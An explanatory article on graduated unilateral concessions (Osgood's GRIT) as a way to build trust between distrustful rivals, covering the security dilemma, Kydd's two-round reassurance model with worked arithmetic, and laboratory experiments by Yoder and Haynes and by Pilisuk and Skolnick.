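# Graduated unilateral concessions as a way to build trust between adversaries

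## The deadlock between distrustful rivals and Osgood's proposal

Graduated unilateral concessions are a strategy for reducing hostility between two sides that do not trust each other. One side, the initiator, publicly gives up a small advantage without a promise of anything in return, and invites the other side, the responder, to make its own concession. If the responder does so, the initiator takes a somewhat larger step. The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed the idea during the Cold War as a way out of the nuclear arms race. He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. His 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, sets it out. People still propose it for new conflicts. In 2022, the American news site Common Dreams published an article by Marc Pilisuk proposing GRIT as an alternative to escalation in Ukraine.

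The strategy addresses the general problem of how one side can convince another that it means no harm when the other has good reason to suspect a trick. Rival states are the usual example, but people may one day face the same problem with AI systems much stronger than they are.

### Why distrustful rivals get stuck

Suppose countries A and B each keep 100 tanks near their shared border, and neither wants to invade. B holds a large military exercise, and A brings up 20 more tanks as a precaution. This worries B, which can learn very little about A's intentions from the number of tanks, because tanks can be used either to stop an invasion or to lead one. B brings up 40 more. A's generals now point to B's 140 tanks as proof that they were right all along. Although both governments acted only as cautious governments would, both countries have spent money and are less safe than before.

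In what political scientists call the security dilemma, each side's measures for its own safety make the other less safe. Even two sides that prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other can end up arming against each other. The usual reference is Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*.

The nuclear arms race had a similar structure. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz opened his article *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) with a passage by Mulford Sibley, an advocate of disarmament. Sibley pointed out that each government had built weapons on its own initiative, without any international agreement, in reaction to what the other had done or was suspected of doing. He asked whether unilateral steps toward peace could be as effective as unilateral steps toward war had been.

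Osgood thought human psychology made the spiral worse. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983) he described "psycho-logic," the habit of assuming that if we are good and fair, our opponents must be equally bad and unfair. The same act, such as sending troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border, seems acceptable when we do it and outrageous when they do. He added that anxious people fall back on their most habitual responses, so leaders find it hardest to think of a new way out when they most need one. According to the Harvard Crimson report *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a disarmament group that every belligerent step provokes another and confirms each side's picture of the other as a bogeyman. He said disarmament negotiations "seem futile" in that atmosphere.

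Distrust can keep A and B from agreeing to go back to 100 tanks even if both would prefer it, because each has to consider what happens if it withdraws and the other doesn't. Bargaining adds another obstacle. The side that makes the first offer looks like the side that needs a deal more, so each has a reason to wait and see what the other will give up. An article on Osgood's proposal in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) described this as a "two-nation waiting game" in which both parties do nothing while trying to force concessions from each other.

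Moving first is also dangerous. *Force and accommodation in world politics* (Spangler, 1991) opens with the problem as described by the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing. Firmness may deter an adversary, but it may also frighten or anger him into a worse conflict. Conciliation may remove a source of conflict, but may also strengthen him and lead him to underestimate one's resolve. A government that can't tell whether its rival is benign or hostile doesn't know which of these mistakes it is about to make.

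### The rules of 1962

Osgood noticed that the arms race already had most of what his strategy needed. By his account, a deliberate strategy of escalation has four features. One side takes steps without the other's agreement, each step pushes the other side to respond, the steps grow gradually, and they raise tension. Osgood proposed keeping the first three without raising tension. If the superpowers were quick to copy each other's hostile moves, he reasoned, they might also copy friendly ones.

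His evidence for this in 1961 was thin. He told his Harvard audience that newspaper editorials in both countries had changed markedly after the Soviet Union returned American airmen from an RB-47 reconnaissance plane and President Kennedy repeated that American U-2 spy flights had stopped. Editorials are weak evidence of government policy, and this was only one exchange of gestures.

Osgood had already used the name in a 1960 report, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*. Clinton St. Quarterly quotes six ground rules from the 1962 book, and Osgood explained the reasons for most of them in later writing.

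The initiator should adjust the risk of each step to the other side's response. It begins with a concession whose loss would not seriously harm it. If the responder makes a genuine concession of reasonable size, the next step can be larger. If the responder does nothing, the initiator continues with steps of about the same risk as before.

The country making concessions should also vary their type and location. Osgood had in mind cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal moves as well as military ones. A country that makes all its concessions in one area, such as nuclear submarines, will soon be weak in that area. Repeated pressure at a single point can also feel like a threat to the other country and limit how it could respond.

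The opponent should be unable to predict where, when or in what field the next step will come until it is announced. Osgood's reason for this is less clear, but presumably an opponent who expects a concession can discount it in advance or prepare to exploit it.

The steps must express a sincere intent to reduce tension. Osgood argued on practical grounds that allies and enemies would soon see through an insincere campaign, and that the Cold War would then get worse. Of the six rules, this one is the least useful guide for the responder, who cannot observe sincerity and would hear the same assurances from a hostile initiator. The other rules therefore have to make good intentions visible.

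The initiator should announce each step publicly before taking it, identify it as part of a deliberate policy, and explicitly invite the other side to reciprocate. Advance notice keeps the step from coming as a shock, and the stated policy offers the opponent an explanation other than a blunder or a trick. The invitation leaves the form of the response open because demanding a particular concession would imply a penalty for refusal, and Osgood believed that making a concession voluntarily softens a side's attitudes more than anything the initiator could do.

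Finally, the initiator should keep going for a considerable time, even without an immediate answer and even if tension rises elsewhere. Osgood compared this to pounding on a nail, and admitted that it was the part of GRIT that most alarmed military men. Their alarm is understandable because the rules set no time limit, so a government following them has no point at which it can conclude that the attempt has failed.

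### The ten criteria and the initiator's own security

Osgood kept revising the list. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that an article he published in 1980 had ten criteria and put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. Security comes first in the ten rules he published in 1983.

Two of Osgood's ten rules limit what the initiator may give up. No step may reduce its ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation if it is attacked with nuclear weapons, or cripple its ability to meet conventional aggression with a conventional response of suitable size. Osgood saw nuclear forces as a "security base" from which a country could afford to take small risks. He also wanted that base kept to the minimum that deterrence requires and openly designed for retaliation only. For conventional forces, he asked for rough parity in the regions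 where the two sides confront each other, but he thought they could maintain it at lower force levels. The initiator should therefore begin in the regions of least tension and move toward the dangerous ones later.

Osgood added two more requirements to make the concessions credible. The initiator must carry out every announced step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything, which he considered the best sign of a firm and sincere intent. The steps must also be as unambiguous and verifiable as possible. He suggested that the early steps, where little is at risk, be ones whose meaning is self-evident, so that they gradually reduce the responder's resistance to inspection before later steps require it.

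The ten rules do not include the one about unpredictability. The rule about sincerity became stricter, because Osgood now said that a government could not mix escalation with de-escalation. He argued that threats and promises provoke incompatible reactions, so each destroys the credibility of the other. In his view, the initiator therefore had to signal a complete change of policy at the start and hold every branch of government to it.

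Spangler, a professor at the US Naval War College, took nearly the opposite view. He admired nineteenth-century statesmen for blending force, threats, inducements and concessions, and his own model of "positive diplomacy" combines restrained force with conciliation. He conceded that such mixtures make it hard to tell which element produced a result. Osgood's version would be easier for both the responder and a historian to interpret, but it requires discipline that few governments manage.

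### A sequence from start to finish

Suppose A, from the earlier example, decides to try GRIT. Osgood's rules do not dictate particular moves, but a sequence might go like this:

1. A's president announces a policy of reducing tension. In 30 days, she says, A will begin sharing data from its early-warning radars, so that B can see for itself that no attack is on the way. (Osgood suggested something close to this in 1961: turning the American warning system into one that worked in both directions.) She invites B to respond in whatever way it likes. B's newspapers call the offer propaganda and its government says nothing. On day 30 A turns on the data link anyway.

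2. B has been silent, so A neither stops nor raises the stakes. It chooses a step of similar risk in a different field, opening its universities to B's students, and again does so on the announced date.

3. B releases some fishermen it has held for a year, without mentioning A's policy. A had not asked for this and it has nothing to do with tanks, but A counts it as an answer and says so publicly. A then takes a larger step and closes a small base on a quiet stretch of the frontier, far from the disputed area.

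4. B exploits the closure by sending patrols into the hills that the base used to overlook. A sends a unit back to that stretch, explains why, and promises to withdraw it when the patrols leave. It doesn't send more tanks to the main border or expel the students.

5. A resumes with something small again, in another place, by inviting B's officers to observe its next exercise. If B pulls back its patrols, A treats the withdrawal as an answer and can start enlarging its steps.

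The early moves follow Osgood's rules fairly directly, but the response to exploitation involves more guesswork. Osgood insisted that the initiator keep the means to resist aggression and persist through hostile events elsewhere. Together, these rules suggest a local and proportionate defense while the rest of the program continues. The return to smaller steps is an inference from the rule of graduated risk. Returning an army unit is a threat, which conflicts somewhat with his ban on mixing threats and promises. B may see it as punishment for taking the hills, even if A sees it only as defending them.

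### How GRIT differs from its neighbors

People often confuse GRIT with tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). In tit-for-tat, a player cooperates on the first move and then copies whatever the other player did last. This works well when the players have no history, but rivals in an arms race already have one. If both have just made a hostile move and both copy each other, they will go on making hostile moves forever. Under GRIT, one of them makes a friendly move in reply to a hostile one, and makes another if the first gets no response. The answer can also differ in kind from the original step, as it did with the fishermen, and the steps can grow.

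GRIT exposes the initiator to greater losses than tit-for-tat does. Against an opponent who always exploits, a tit-for-tat player loses one round and then stops cooperating, while a GRIT initiator who makes ten unanswered one-unit concessions loses ten units. Osgood argued in GRIT's defense that doing nothing is also risky, and that with GRIT the risk "comes in small packages."

Appeasement, as critics use the word, means giving an aggressor what he demands in the hope that he will stop making demands. In GRIT, the initiator chooses a concession that nobody has demanded, keeps its power to retaliate, and takes bigger risks only after the other side has given something. Osgood knew that an opponent might miss the difference. He warned against opening with a large, sudden move, because the opponent could read it as a lack of confidence and become more aggressive. Spangler says the old European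 diplomats did not regard conciliation as necessarily a sign of weakness. That was easier for them because many of their counterparts shared the view.

Unilateral disarmament is a much bigger step than GRIT. Horowitz defined it as one side totally and rapidly dismantling its military, or at least its nuclear weapons, regardless of what the other does. Its supporters expect the other side to follow, but they have no fallback if it doesn't. Osgood's limits on what the initiator may give up rule out such disarmament. Horowitz also described a unilateral arms limitation system, in which a country caps its own forces and often states publicly what it will do if anyone takes advantage. This is closer to GRIT in its caution, though its purpose is to regulate conflict rather than to win the other side's trust.

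In negotiated arms control, the parties agree in writing on what each will give up before they act. Under GRIT, they act first and may never sign a document. Osgood said in his book that the process was "more like courtship than marriage," with each side sometimes leading and sometimes following. Wagner (1991), in *Processes for Impasse Resolution*, accordingly classified GRIT as a method for getting rivals to the negotiating table, alongside workshops that bring officials from both sides together, rather than as a method for bargaining once they are there. Heinrich, in *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism*, took up unilateral steps for a related reason, at a time when formal arms control was in trouble. By 1983 Osgood had little patience with treaties and described the two rounds of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as agreements to increase nuclear capabilities on both sides.

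### Etzioni's gradualism and Horowitz's doubts

The closest variant of GRIT was the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's "gradualism." It too begins with a series of limited unilateral gestures that require no response, meant to open communication and build some trust. These gestures were part of a longer program in which arms control would freeze the growth of arsenals as a step toward abolishing them. *'Gradualist' Stresses Synchronized Peace*, a Crimson report of a talk he gave in February 1962, describes his call to address the Cold War, the arms race and their underlying conflicts in a synchronized way. He wanted conventional weapons cut before nuclear ones because he thought conventional weapons, as the instruments of armed subversion, were a likely route to war. Unlike Osgood, who offered a procedure and left the order of the cuts mostly to circumstances, Etzioni set a final goal and a rough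 timetable.

Horowitz sympathized with the aims and the people behind them, but thought they had a strategy without a theory. His definition of a unilateral initiative is stricter than Osgood's in one respect. He wrote that an initiative is bona fide only if no demand for reciprocal action precedes or follows it, whereas Osgood told the initiator to explicitly invite reciprocation every time.

Horowitz and Osgood differ less than they first appear to. Horowitz allowed an initiator to urge the other side to do likewise, and Osgood warned against anything that sounded like a demand. They differ over pressure. Osgood wanted the invitation to make clear that the process depends on responses of an appropriate size, and he wanted world opinion to press a government that gave none. A responder could reasonably see an invitation backed by world opinion as a polite demand. But a concession with no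 invitation might puzzle the other side, or be accepted with nothing given in return. Osgood's version seems more workable, provided that the initiator carries out the step even when the other side doesn't respond.

Horowitz argued more broadly that unilateralists assumed too much. They expected the American and Soviet systems to converge, but he saw no reason why similar economies should stop competing. They also assumed that officials under stress would respond to reasonable gestures and that altruism was as strong a motive as self-interest. He thought they overlooked people at home with a stake in the conflict, such as workers in weapons factories, who might fear peace initiatives more than the Cold War.

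Some of these criticisms do not apply to Osgood. Horowitz was also discussing writers such as Sibley and Erich Fromm, who had argued for unilateral disarmament, whereas Osgood's strategy keeps a nuclear deterrent and so does not rest on altruism. GRIT needs each side to react to what the other does, which the arms race suggested they would, but it does not need their economies to converge. The objection that officials are irrational is harder to answer, because Osgood's own psychological theory supports it. If people interpret everything an enemy does as further proof of his wickedness, they will interpret his concessions that way too. Osgood could reply only that a long run of clear, verifiable acts would eventually persuade them. The objection about domestic politics also stands, though Etzioni had anticipated it and wanted to organize support through churches and unions so that ordinary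 voters could endorse peace "without embarrassment."

Horowitz preferred to begin with bilateral measures, including a halt to the spread of nuclear weapons, yearly cuts in arms spending and a non-aggression treaty between the two alliances. He thought unilateral initiatives would be more feasible once negotiations had improved the climate. He may be right, but this assumes that the rivals can negotiate, which the deadlock prevents.

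### Wheeler's objection

Bidgood cites a 2018 criticism by Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, that GRIT itself does not ensure that the parties will prove trustworthy on other issues where the stakes are higher. B may behave well over fishermen and students because it has little to gain from behaving badly, but the temptation to cheat grows as the stakes rise with each round.

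The natural reply is the rule of graduated risk. Osgood claimed that relative risk stays roughly constant because the initiator takes larger steps only after receiving larger responses. Simple arithmetic shows what this could mean. Let p be A's trust in B, meaning the probability A assigns to B being benign, and let L be what A loses if B exploits a step. If a hostile B would exploit the step and a benign B would not, A's expected loss is (1 − p) × L. Suppose A wants to keep its expected loss at 1. When p is 0.5, A can accept a step with L = 2. If B's responses raise p to 0.75, A can accept L = 4, and at p = 0.9 it can accept L = 10, five times the initial L, with the same expected loss.

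This answers part of Wheeler's objection. A is not reckless to raise the stakes if its trust has risen for good reasons. But the calculation does not make B cooperate, and a hostile B now has a prize of 10 instead of 2. The calculation also depends heavily on p being right. If a hostile B would have answered the small early steps just as readily as a benign one, those answers are no evidence of B's intentions, and p should still be 0.5. If A has nevertheless raised p to 0.9 and takes the step with L = 10, its expected loss is 5, five times what A believes it to be.

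The security rules also protect A by capping L. However well B has behaved, A never takes a step so large that it could not defend itself afterwards. This protects A from ruin, but it also means that under GRIT neither side has to rely on trust alone where survival is at stake. The cap is available only to a side that can already retaliate.

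## When a concession is evidence of good intentions

How much A should learn when B reciprocates a small concession depends on how likely a hostile B would have been to do the same. Suppose A's trust is 0.5, and nine in ten benign governments would reciprocate a certain concession but only three in ten hostile ones would. Of 100 governments that B could be, 50 are benign and 45 of those would reciprocate, while 50 are hostile and 15 of those would. So 45 of the 60 that reciprocate are benign, and A's trust should rise to 0.75 if B reciprocates.

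The same reasoning applies to B when A makes the opening concession. The concession is evidence of good intentions only if a hostile side would be less likely to make it, usually because a hostile side would lose too much by doing so. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal.

This seems to favor large concessions, but a benign government that distrusts its rival can't risk making them. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) showed that, under a fairly mild condition, a concession can be small enough for a benign government to make but too large for a hostile one. He used the result to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War, and took the argument further in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

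### Kydd's two rounds

In Kydd's model, two sides interact over two rounds. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate by making a concession or defect by withholding it. Each side knows whether it is benign or hostile, but not which the other is. Both start with the same level of trust, t. After the first round, each side sees what the other did and revises its trust before choosing again in the second round, where the stakes are usually higher.

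The stake ratio α is how much everything in round one is worth as a fraction of what it is worth in round two. For example, if countries A and B make a decision about 20 tanks in round one and about all 100 in round two, α is 0.2.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested the model with real money, and its payoffs make a convenient example. Each side receives the following amounts in dollars in round two, and the same amounts multiplied by α in round one.

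| Outcome for one side | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | 0 | 0 |

Both types lose 1/3 by cooperating with a partner who defects. They differ only when the partner cooperates, in which case a benign side does better by cooperating too and a hostile side does better by defecting. Game theorists call the benign side's preferences a stag hunt and the hostile side's a prisoner's dilemma.

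Without round one, cooperation would make sense for a benign side only if its trust, t, were at least 1/2. A benign side that cooperates gets 1 if its partner is benign and 0 otherwise, for an average of t. If it defects, it gets 2/3 from a benign partner and 1/3 from a hostile one, for an average of (1 + t)/3, which equals t when t is 1/2. Two benign sides with trust of only 1/3 will therefore both defect and get 1/3 each, although they would get 1 each if both cooperated. Round one gives them a chance to raise their trust before the large decision.

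### Why the first step can be too small or too large

Suppose everyone expects benign sides to cooperate in round one and hostile sides to defect. In round two, benign sides will cooperate only if both sides cooperated in round one. We can check whether each type would want to behave as expected when t is 1/3.

A hostile side could imitate a benign one by cooperating in round one. This lowers its payoff by α/3 whatever its partner does, because it gets 2/3 instead of 1 from a partner who cooperates and 0 instead of 1/3 from one who defects. It might then exploit a trusting partner in round two and receive 1 instead of 1/3. This gain of 2/3 is possible only if the partner is benign, so the expected gain is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22.

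A benign side that cooperates in round one also has an expected gain of 0.22 in round two, since it will get 1 instead of 1/3 if its partner is benign. But its expected loss from cooperating in round one is smaller than a hostile side's. It loses α/3 if its partner is hostile and gains α/3 if its partner is benign. Because a hostile partner is twice as likely as a benign one, its expected loss is α/9.

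Of the steps α = 0.2, 1 and 3, only the middle one reveals whether a side is benign or hostile. With α = 0.2, a hostile side loses 0.07 by imitating a benign one but gets a chance worth 0.22, so it will imitate. With α = 1, a hostile side would lose 0.33 by imitating and refuses, while a benign side expects to lose 0.11 and goes ahead. With α = 3, even a benign side expects to lose 0.33 and does not dare to cooperate.

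The same reasoning gives both limits for any trust below 1/2. A hostile side will not imitate if the cost, α/3, is at least as large as the value of the chance to exploit a benign partner later, 2t/3. So:

α ≥ 2t

A benign side will cooperate if its expected loss in round one is no larger than the value of the chance to cooperate with a benign partner later. It loses α/3 with probability 1 − t and gains α/3 with probability t, so its expected loss is α(1 − 2t)/3. This must not exceed 2t/3, which gives:

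α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

Between these limits the outcome is separating, meaning that benign sides cooperate and hostile sides defect, so each side knows the other's type before round two. Outside these limits, each side learns less about the other.

If the step is too large, everyone defects in both rounds and nobody learns anything. If it is too small, hostile sides imitate benign ones by cooperating in round one. When trust is below 1/2, they can't all do this every time, because cooperation would then leave trust unchanged, benign sides would defect in round two, and imitation would gain nothing. If trust is 1/3, for example, cooperation can raise it to at least 1/2 only if hostile sides imitate no more than half the time. Hostile sides therefore imitate only some of the time, so a concession is weak evidence of good intentions, and benign sides sometimes believe it and regret it.

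Small steps are more dangerous when trust is above 1/2. Benign sides are then willing to cooperate in round two without any evidence, so every hostile side can safely cooperate in round one and exploit its partner afterwards. In this pooling outcome, a government would see a hostile partner behave perfectly until the large betrayal.

### A range that always exists and soon becomes narrow

The upper limit is the lower limit divided by 1 − 2t. For any trust between 0 and 1/2, this divisor is less than 1, so the upper limit is always higher. Some step of the right size therefore exists however little the sides trust each other, though sides that trust each other less need to start with a smaller one. Kydd concluded in his book, in a passage that Yoder and Haynes quote, that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with."

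The result depends on benign sides always being somewhat more willing than hostile ones to risk cooperating. Both types risk the same loss if the partner defects, but a hostile side that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit a partner who cooperates. This is the condition in Kydd's 2000 article, where reassurance can work if trustworthy actors will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

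With these payoffs, the range looks like this:

| Trust (t) | Smallest step that hostile sides won't imitate | Largest step that benign sides will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

A has a lot of room for error when trust is 1/3 but very little when it is 0.1. If the payoffs are proportional to the number of tanks and the later decision concerns 100 of them, then at a trust of 0.1 the opening step has to be between 20 and 25 tanks. A hostile side would be willing to pull back ten as part of a deception, and a benign one would be afraid to pull back 30. The width of the acceptable range is 4t²/(1 − 2t), where t is the level of trust, so it shrinks by more than three quarters each time trust halves. Kydd is right that it never reaches zero, but at a trust of 0.01 the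 range runs only from 0.0200 to 0.0204, which is too narrow to be much use to a foreign ministry.

Even a step of the right size can fail, because there is always another equilibrium in which both sides defect in both rounds. If each side expects the other to defect whatever it does, neither has a reason to make a concession. Kydd set this outcome aside, arguing that sides with enough trust would be unlikely to settle on it when a more profitable one was available. That seems fair for a model, but rivals with decades of hostility behind them may well expect defection. Osgood's rule that the initiator announce its policy and invite an answer could help by giving a benign responder a reason to expect cooperation.

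### What the model changes in GRIT

Osgood's rules limit how much the initiator may risk in its first step, but they do not set a minimum. Kydd's model suggests they should. Suppose trust is 0.1 and A opens with a step worth 2% of the later stakes. A hostile side would lose only a tenth as much by imitating that step as the chance to betray B later is worth. Osgood would have approved of A's caution, but B would be right to learn almost nothing about A's intentions from the concession. Osgood did ask for a reasonably large response before the initiator took a larger step, and the model gives a reason to apply the same standard to the initiator.

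GRIT also differs from Kydd's model in that the responder sees the concession before deciding whether to answer it, whereas the model's two sides choose simultaneously. A benign GRIT responder knows that the initiator has already cooperated, so it can cooperate without risk and gain α/3 by doing so.

A's concession can also give a hostile B a reason to reciprocate. Suppose the concession has convinced B that A is benign and will take the larger step if B reciprocates. A hostile B then has a certain opportunity to exploit A later, worth 2/3, instead of a small chance of one. B will give up α/3 for that opportunity whenever α is less than 2, meaning that A's step is less than twice as large as the later stakes.

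The more convincing A's opening concession is, the less A can learn from a matching concession by B. This makes more precise Wheeler's objection that good behavior on small matters may not carry over to large ones. B's concession is better evidence if B gives up more than A did, or if B makes it before it is confident that A is benign.

### The model in the laboratory

Kydd's results describe what perfectly rational players would do. To find out what people actually do in the same situation, Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game at Purdue University. The experiment had 18 sessions, with subjects playing 24 to 43 games per session, and produced 8,046 observations.

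For each game, the experimenters paired the players at random and assigned each a benign or hostile type. Players knew their own type and the probability that their partner was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. The stake ratio was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. After round one, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type and stated how confident they were in the guess. A correct guess earned them 50 cents. Then they played round two.

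Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favored the theory. In 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stake ratio, a rational benign player should have cooperated in round one. In 14 of them, every pair of benign players should have cooperated in round two. They reasoned that if the theory failed under these conditions, it would be unlikely to succeed under others.

The players responded to the size of the first step as Kydd's model predicts. Benign players cooperated about equally often at stake ratios of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often above that. Hostile players cooperated much less often at 0.4 than at 0.2. As a result, benign players sent under 60% of the cooperative signals at a ratio of 0.2 but nearly 85% at a ratio of 2. About half of all the players were benign, so a concession at the smallest stakes was only weak evidence of good intentions.

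The players seem to have understood this, since their trust rose more after a partner cooperated at high stakes than at low ones. Pairs of benign players did best in the middle of the range, where concessions were fairly common and fairly believable.

Even at the most successful stake ratio, α = 0.6, benign pairs reached mutual cooperation in round two only just over 40% of the time, with all three trust levels combined. At the lowest trust level, 1/3, they fell into conflict (at least one of them defected in round two) 60–80% of the time, even at stake ratios between 0.4 and 1. The model predicts complete success at α = 0.8 and α = 1.

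High trust helped, though less than it should have. At a trust of 2/3, a benign player should cooperate in round two without any evidence, because 2/3 is above the threshold of 1/2. But benign pairs at this level cooperated in round two no more than 54% of the time.

### Why so many benign players failed

Many benign players never made the first concession. When cooperating in round one was the rational choice, given how other subjects actually behaved, benign players defected 43.4% of the time. If two players each cooperate 57% of the time and decide independently, both will cooperate only about 32% of the time.

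This caution cost them money. At the highest trust level and a stake ratio of 0.6, cooperating in round one earned 91 cents on average and defecting earned 65. Yoder and Haynes allow that some players may simply have disliked risk, but they also found a difference in beliefs. They looked at benign players in situations where rational, risk-neutral players should have cooperated. When the partner cooperated, those who had cooperated themselves raised their trust by 0.254 on average, compared with 0.189 for those who had defected. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time against 79% for the cooperators.

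If unjustified pessimism means that only a fraction b of benign players cooperate, the chance of meeting a cooperative partner falls from t to bt, which replaces t in both limits. With t = 1/3 and b = 0.57, the separating range falls from 0.67–2 to about 0.38–0.61. This would help explain why reassurance in Yoder and Haynes's preliminary trials, which used only the lowest trust level, worked best at smaller stakes than the theory had predicted. It also means that a benign government should choose a smaller first step if it thinks the other side might be benign but timid.

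The players were students playing for a dollar. Yoder and Haynes suggest that experienced policymakers might reason better, in which case real cooperation could come closer to Kydd's predictions. Leaders might also be more frightened, since a mistake could lead to war. The players had no way to explain themselves, and a benign player whose concession went unanswered could not persist as Osgood recommended. The experiment is good evidence that the size of a concession affects how much people learn from it, but these differences mean we should not apply its exact success rates to diplomacy.

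### Can anyone find the right size?

Kydd's critics doubt that governments can use his range. Many of them are offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about each other because no higher authority protects them. Yoder and Haynes call this objection a "Goldilocks problem", in which a concession is in practice nearly always either too small to be believed or too dangerous to make.

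Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defense has the advantage over attack, a state reveals little about its motives by buying only defensive weapons, even if others can tell them from offensive ones. Hostile states will want defensive weapons too, because they work better. To stand out, a peaceful state has to make a large concession, which may leave it vulnerable. Montgomery concludes that states can safely reveal their motives only when the two kinds of weapon are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

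The political scientist Sebastian Rosato is more pessimistic. His book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* argues that great powers can rarely if ever be confident of each other's benign intentions, because the necessary information is hard to get. He applies this even to supposedly friendly pairs, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906. In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to an earlier version of the argument. Rosato (2026) remains pessimistic, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

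This goes too far as a claim about rational governments. A rational government would not treat a 10% chance that its rival is benign as zero, or ignore a concession that hostile states rarely make. But even if reassurance is possible in principle, Rosato could still be right in practice if governments nearly always miss the range, and there are good reasons to think that they often would.

The initiator has to know how much the other side trusts it. Suppose A believes that B's trust in A is 0.15 and chooses a step of 0.35, which is within the range of 0.30 to 0.43. If B's trust is really 0.1, a benign B can risk only 0.25, so it will defect. A will then wrongly conclude that B is hostile because of a fairly small error in estimating B's trust.

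*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) adds several complications to the basic model. One is that military restraint can leave a state vulnerable to third countries as well as to the rival it wants to reassure. If this reduces the payoff from cooperating in round one by α/3 for either type, the range at t = 1/3 shrinks from 0.67–2 to 0.33–0.5. The range still exists because the lower payoff also discourages hostile states from cooperating. It could disappear if the reduction fell mainly on benign states, for example because they had more to fear from a common neighbor.

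Shifts in power weaken a concession's value as evidence even more. A hostile state that is growing stronger has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough not to. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. American observers knew that even a hostile China would want to avoid opposition while its economy grew, so they could learn little about its aims from its cooperation.

If growing power doubles what a hostile side in the model can gain by exploiting its partner in round two, while a benign side's payoffs stay the same, the smallest revealing step rises from 2t to 4t. When trust (t) is 1/3, steps between 1.33 and 2 still separate the types. When trust is 0.1, the smallest revealing step is 0.4, but a benign side will still risk at most 0.25, so no step fully separates them. Kydd's guarantee depends on the temptation to betray not growing in this way, although Yoder notes that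 partly credible signals often remain possible.

Yoder also questions the idea that a state is simply benign or hostile. Kydd imagined that two states might begin with a trade treaty and move on to a security treaty. But their aims may be compatible in trade and incompatible in security, and a state that wants to hide its aims will try to make the other confuse the two. This is a problem for Osgood's advice to spread concessions over many fields. B may be sincere in releasing the fishermen, but A may still learn very little from it about what B wants to do with its tanks.

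Instead of making a concession that requires sacrifice, a government might try to reassure its adversary with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. An honest government would lose nothing by making such a promise. Yoder thinks that this works better for threats than for reassurance, since hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for abandoning a concession to the enemy. Carrying out each announced step, as Osgood insisted, therefore matters more than announcing it.

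Domestic reforms may be easier to get right. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarizes an argument by Roseanne McManus and her coauthors that such reforms can reveal a state's intentions without giving its rival much to exploit, a property called payoff independence.

Yoder and Haynes's experiment supports Kydd on the basic mechanism, but suggests that the range in which concessions are informative is less sharply bounded than the equations imply. Trustworthy and untrustworthy players behaved somewhat differently even at trust levels where the model predicts that all players would cooperate in round one, so a concession of roughly the right size can still give some evidence of intentions. The worst-case thinking that offensive realists attribute to the international system appeared in only some players, although all faced the same rules. Yoder and Haynes take this as a sign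 that it comes from individual psychology or national institutions.

The critics can point to how often benign players failed and to the effect of low initial trust, which Kydd had thought a smaller step could overcome. The experiment was also easier than the real problem, because the experimenters supplied the size of the first step and the other side's level of trust, which governments must work out for themselves. The lowest trust they tested was 1/3, where the range is still wide, but the Cold War governments that Osgood wanted to help probably trusted each other much less. At a trust of 0.1 or below, only theory supports the claim that a workable first step exists, and the critics' doubts about precision seem justified.

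Governments may be able to widen the range instead of judging the size of a concession more accurately. Yoder suggests that a state maintain limited protection whatever its rival does, which gives a hostile rival less to gain from pretending to be friendly. If this halves the gain from a later betrayal without reducing the benefits of mutual cooperation, the smallest revealing step falls from 2t to t. At a trust of 0.1, the range then runs from 0.1 to 0.25, three times as wide as before. Osgood's rules about keeping the means to retaliate could have the same effect. He intended them to help the initiator survive a mistake, but they may also make its rival's small concessions easier to believe.

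## Experiments on how people respond to conciliatory moves

Yoder and Haynes's players couldn't announce a policy or keep making concessions that went unanswered. Psychologists had been testing these parts of GRIT since the 1960s, usually with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player always earns more in a single round by defecting.

In most of these experiments, the subject's opponent was a program following a schedule. Every subject in a condition therefore faced the same opponent, so the experimenters could measure the effect of a particular strategy. But because no person played the initiator, the experiments are better evidence of how responders behave than of what it is like to take the risk of going first.

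### Announcing a concession and carrying it out

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick ran one of the early tests of GRIT. In *Inducing Trust* (1968), they turned the prisoner's dilemma into a small arms race in which players could keep missiles or convert them into factories. Some subjects played against a conciliatory program that was always slightly more cooperative than they had just been. When the program also announced its moves honestly in advance, subjects cooperated more than they usually did when playing each other. But a program that matched the subject's behavior also did well. This supports answering the other side in kind at least as much as it supports the extra generosity Osgood recommended.

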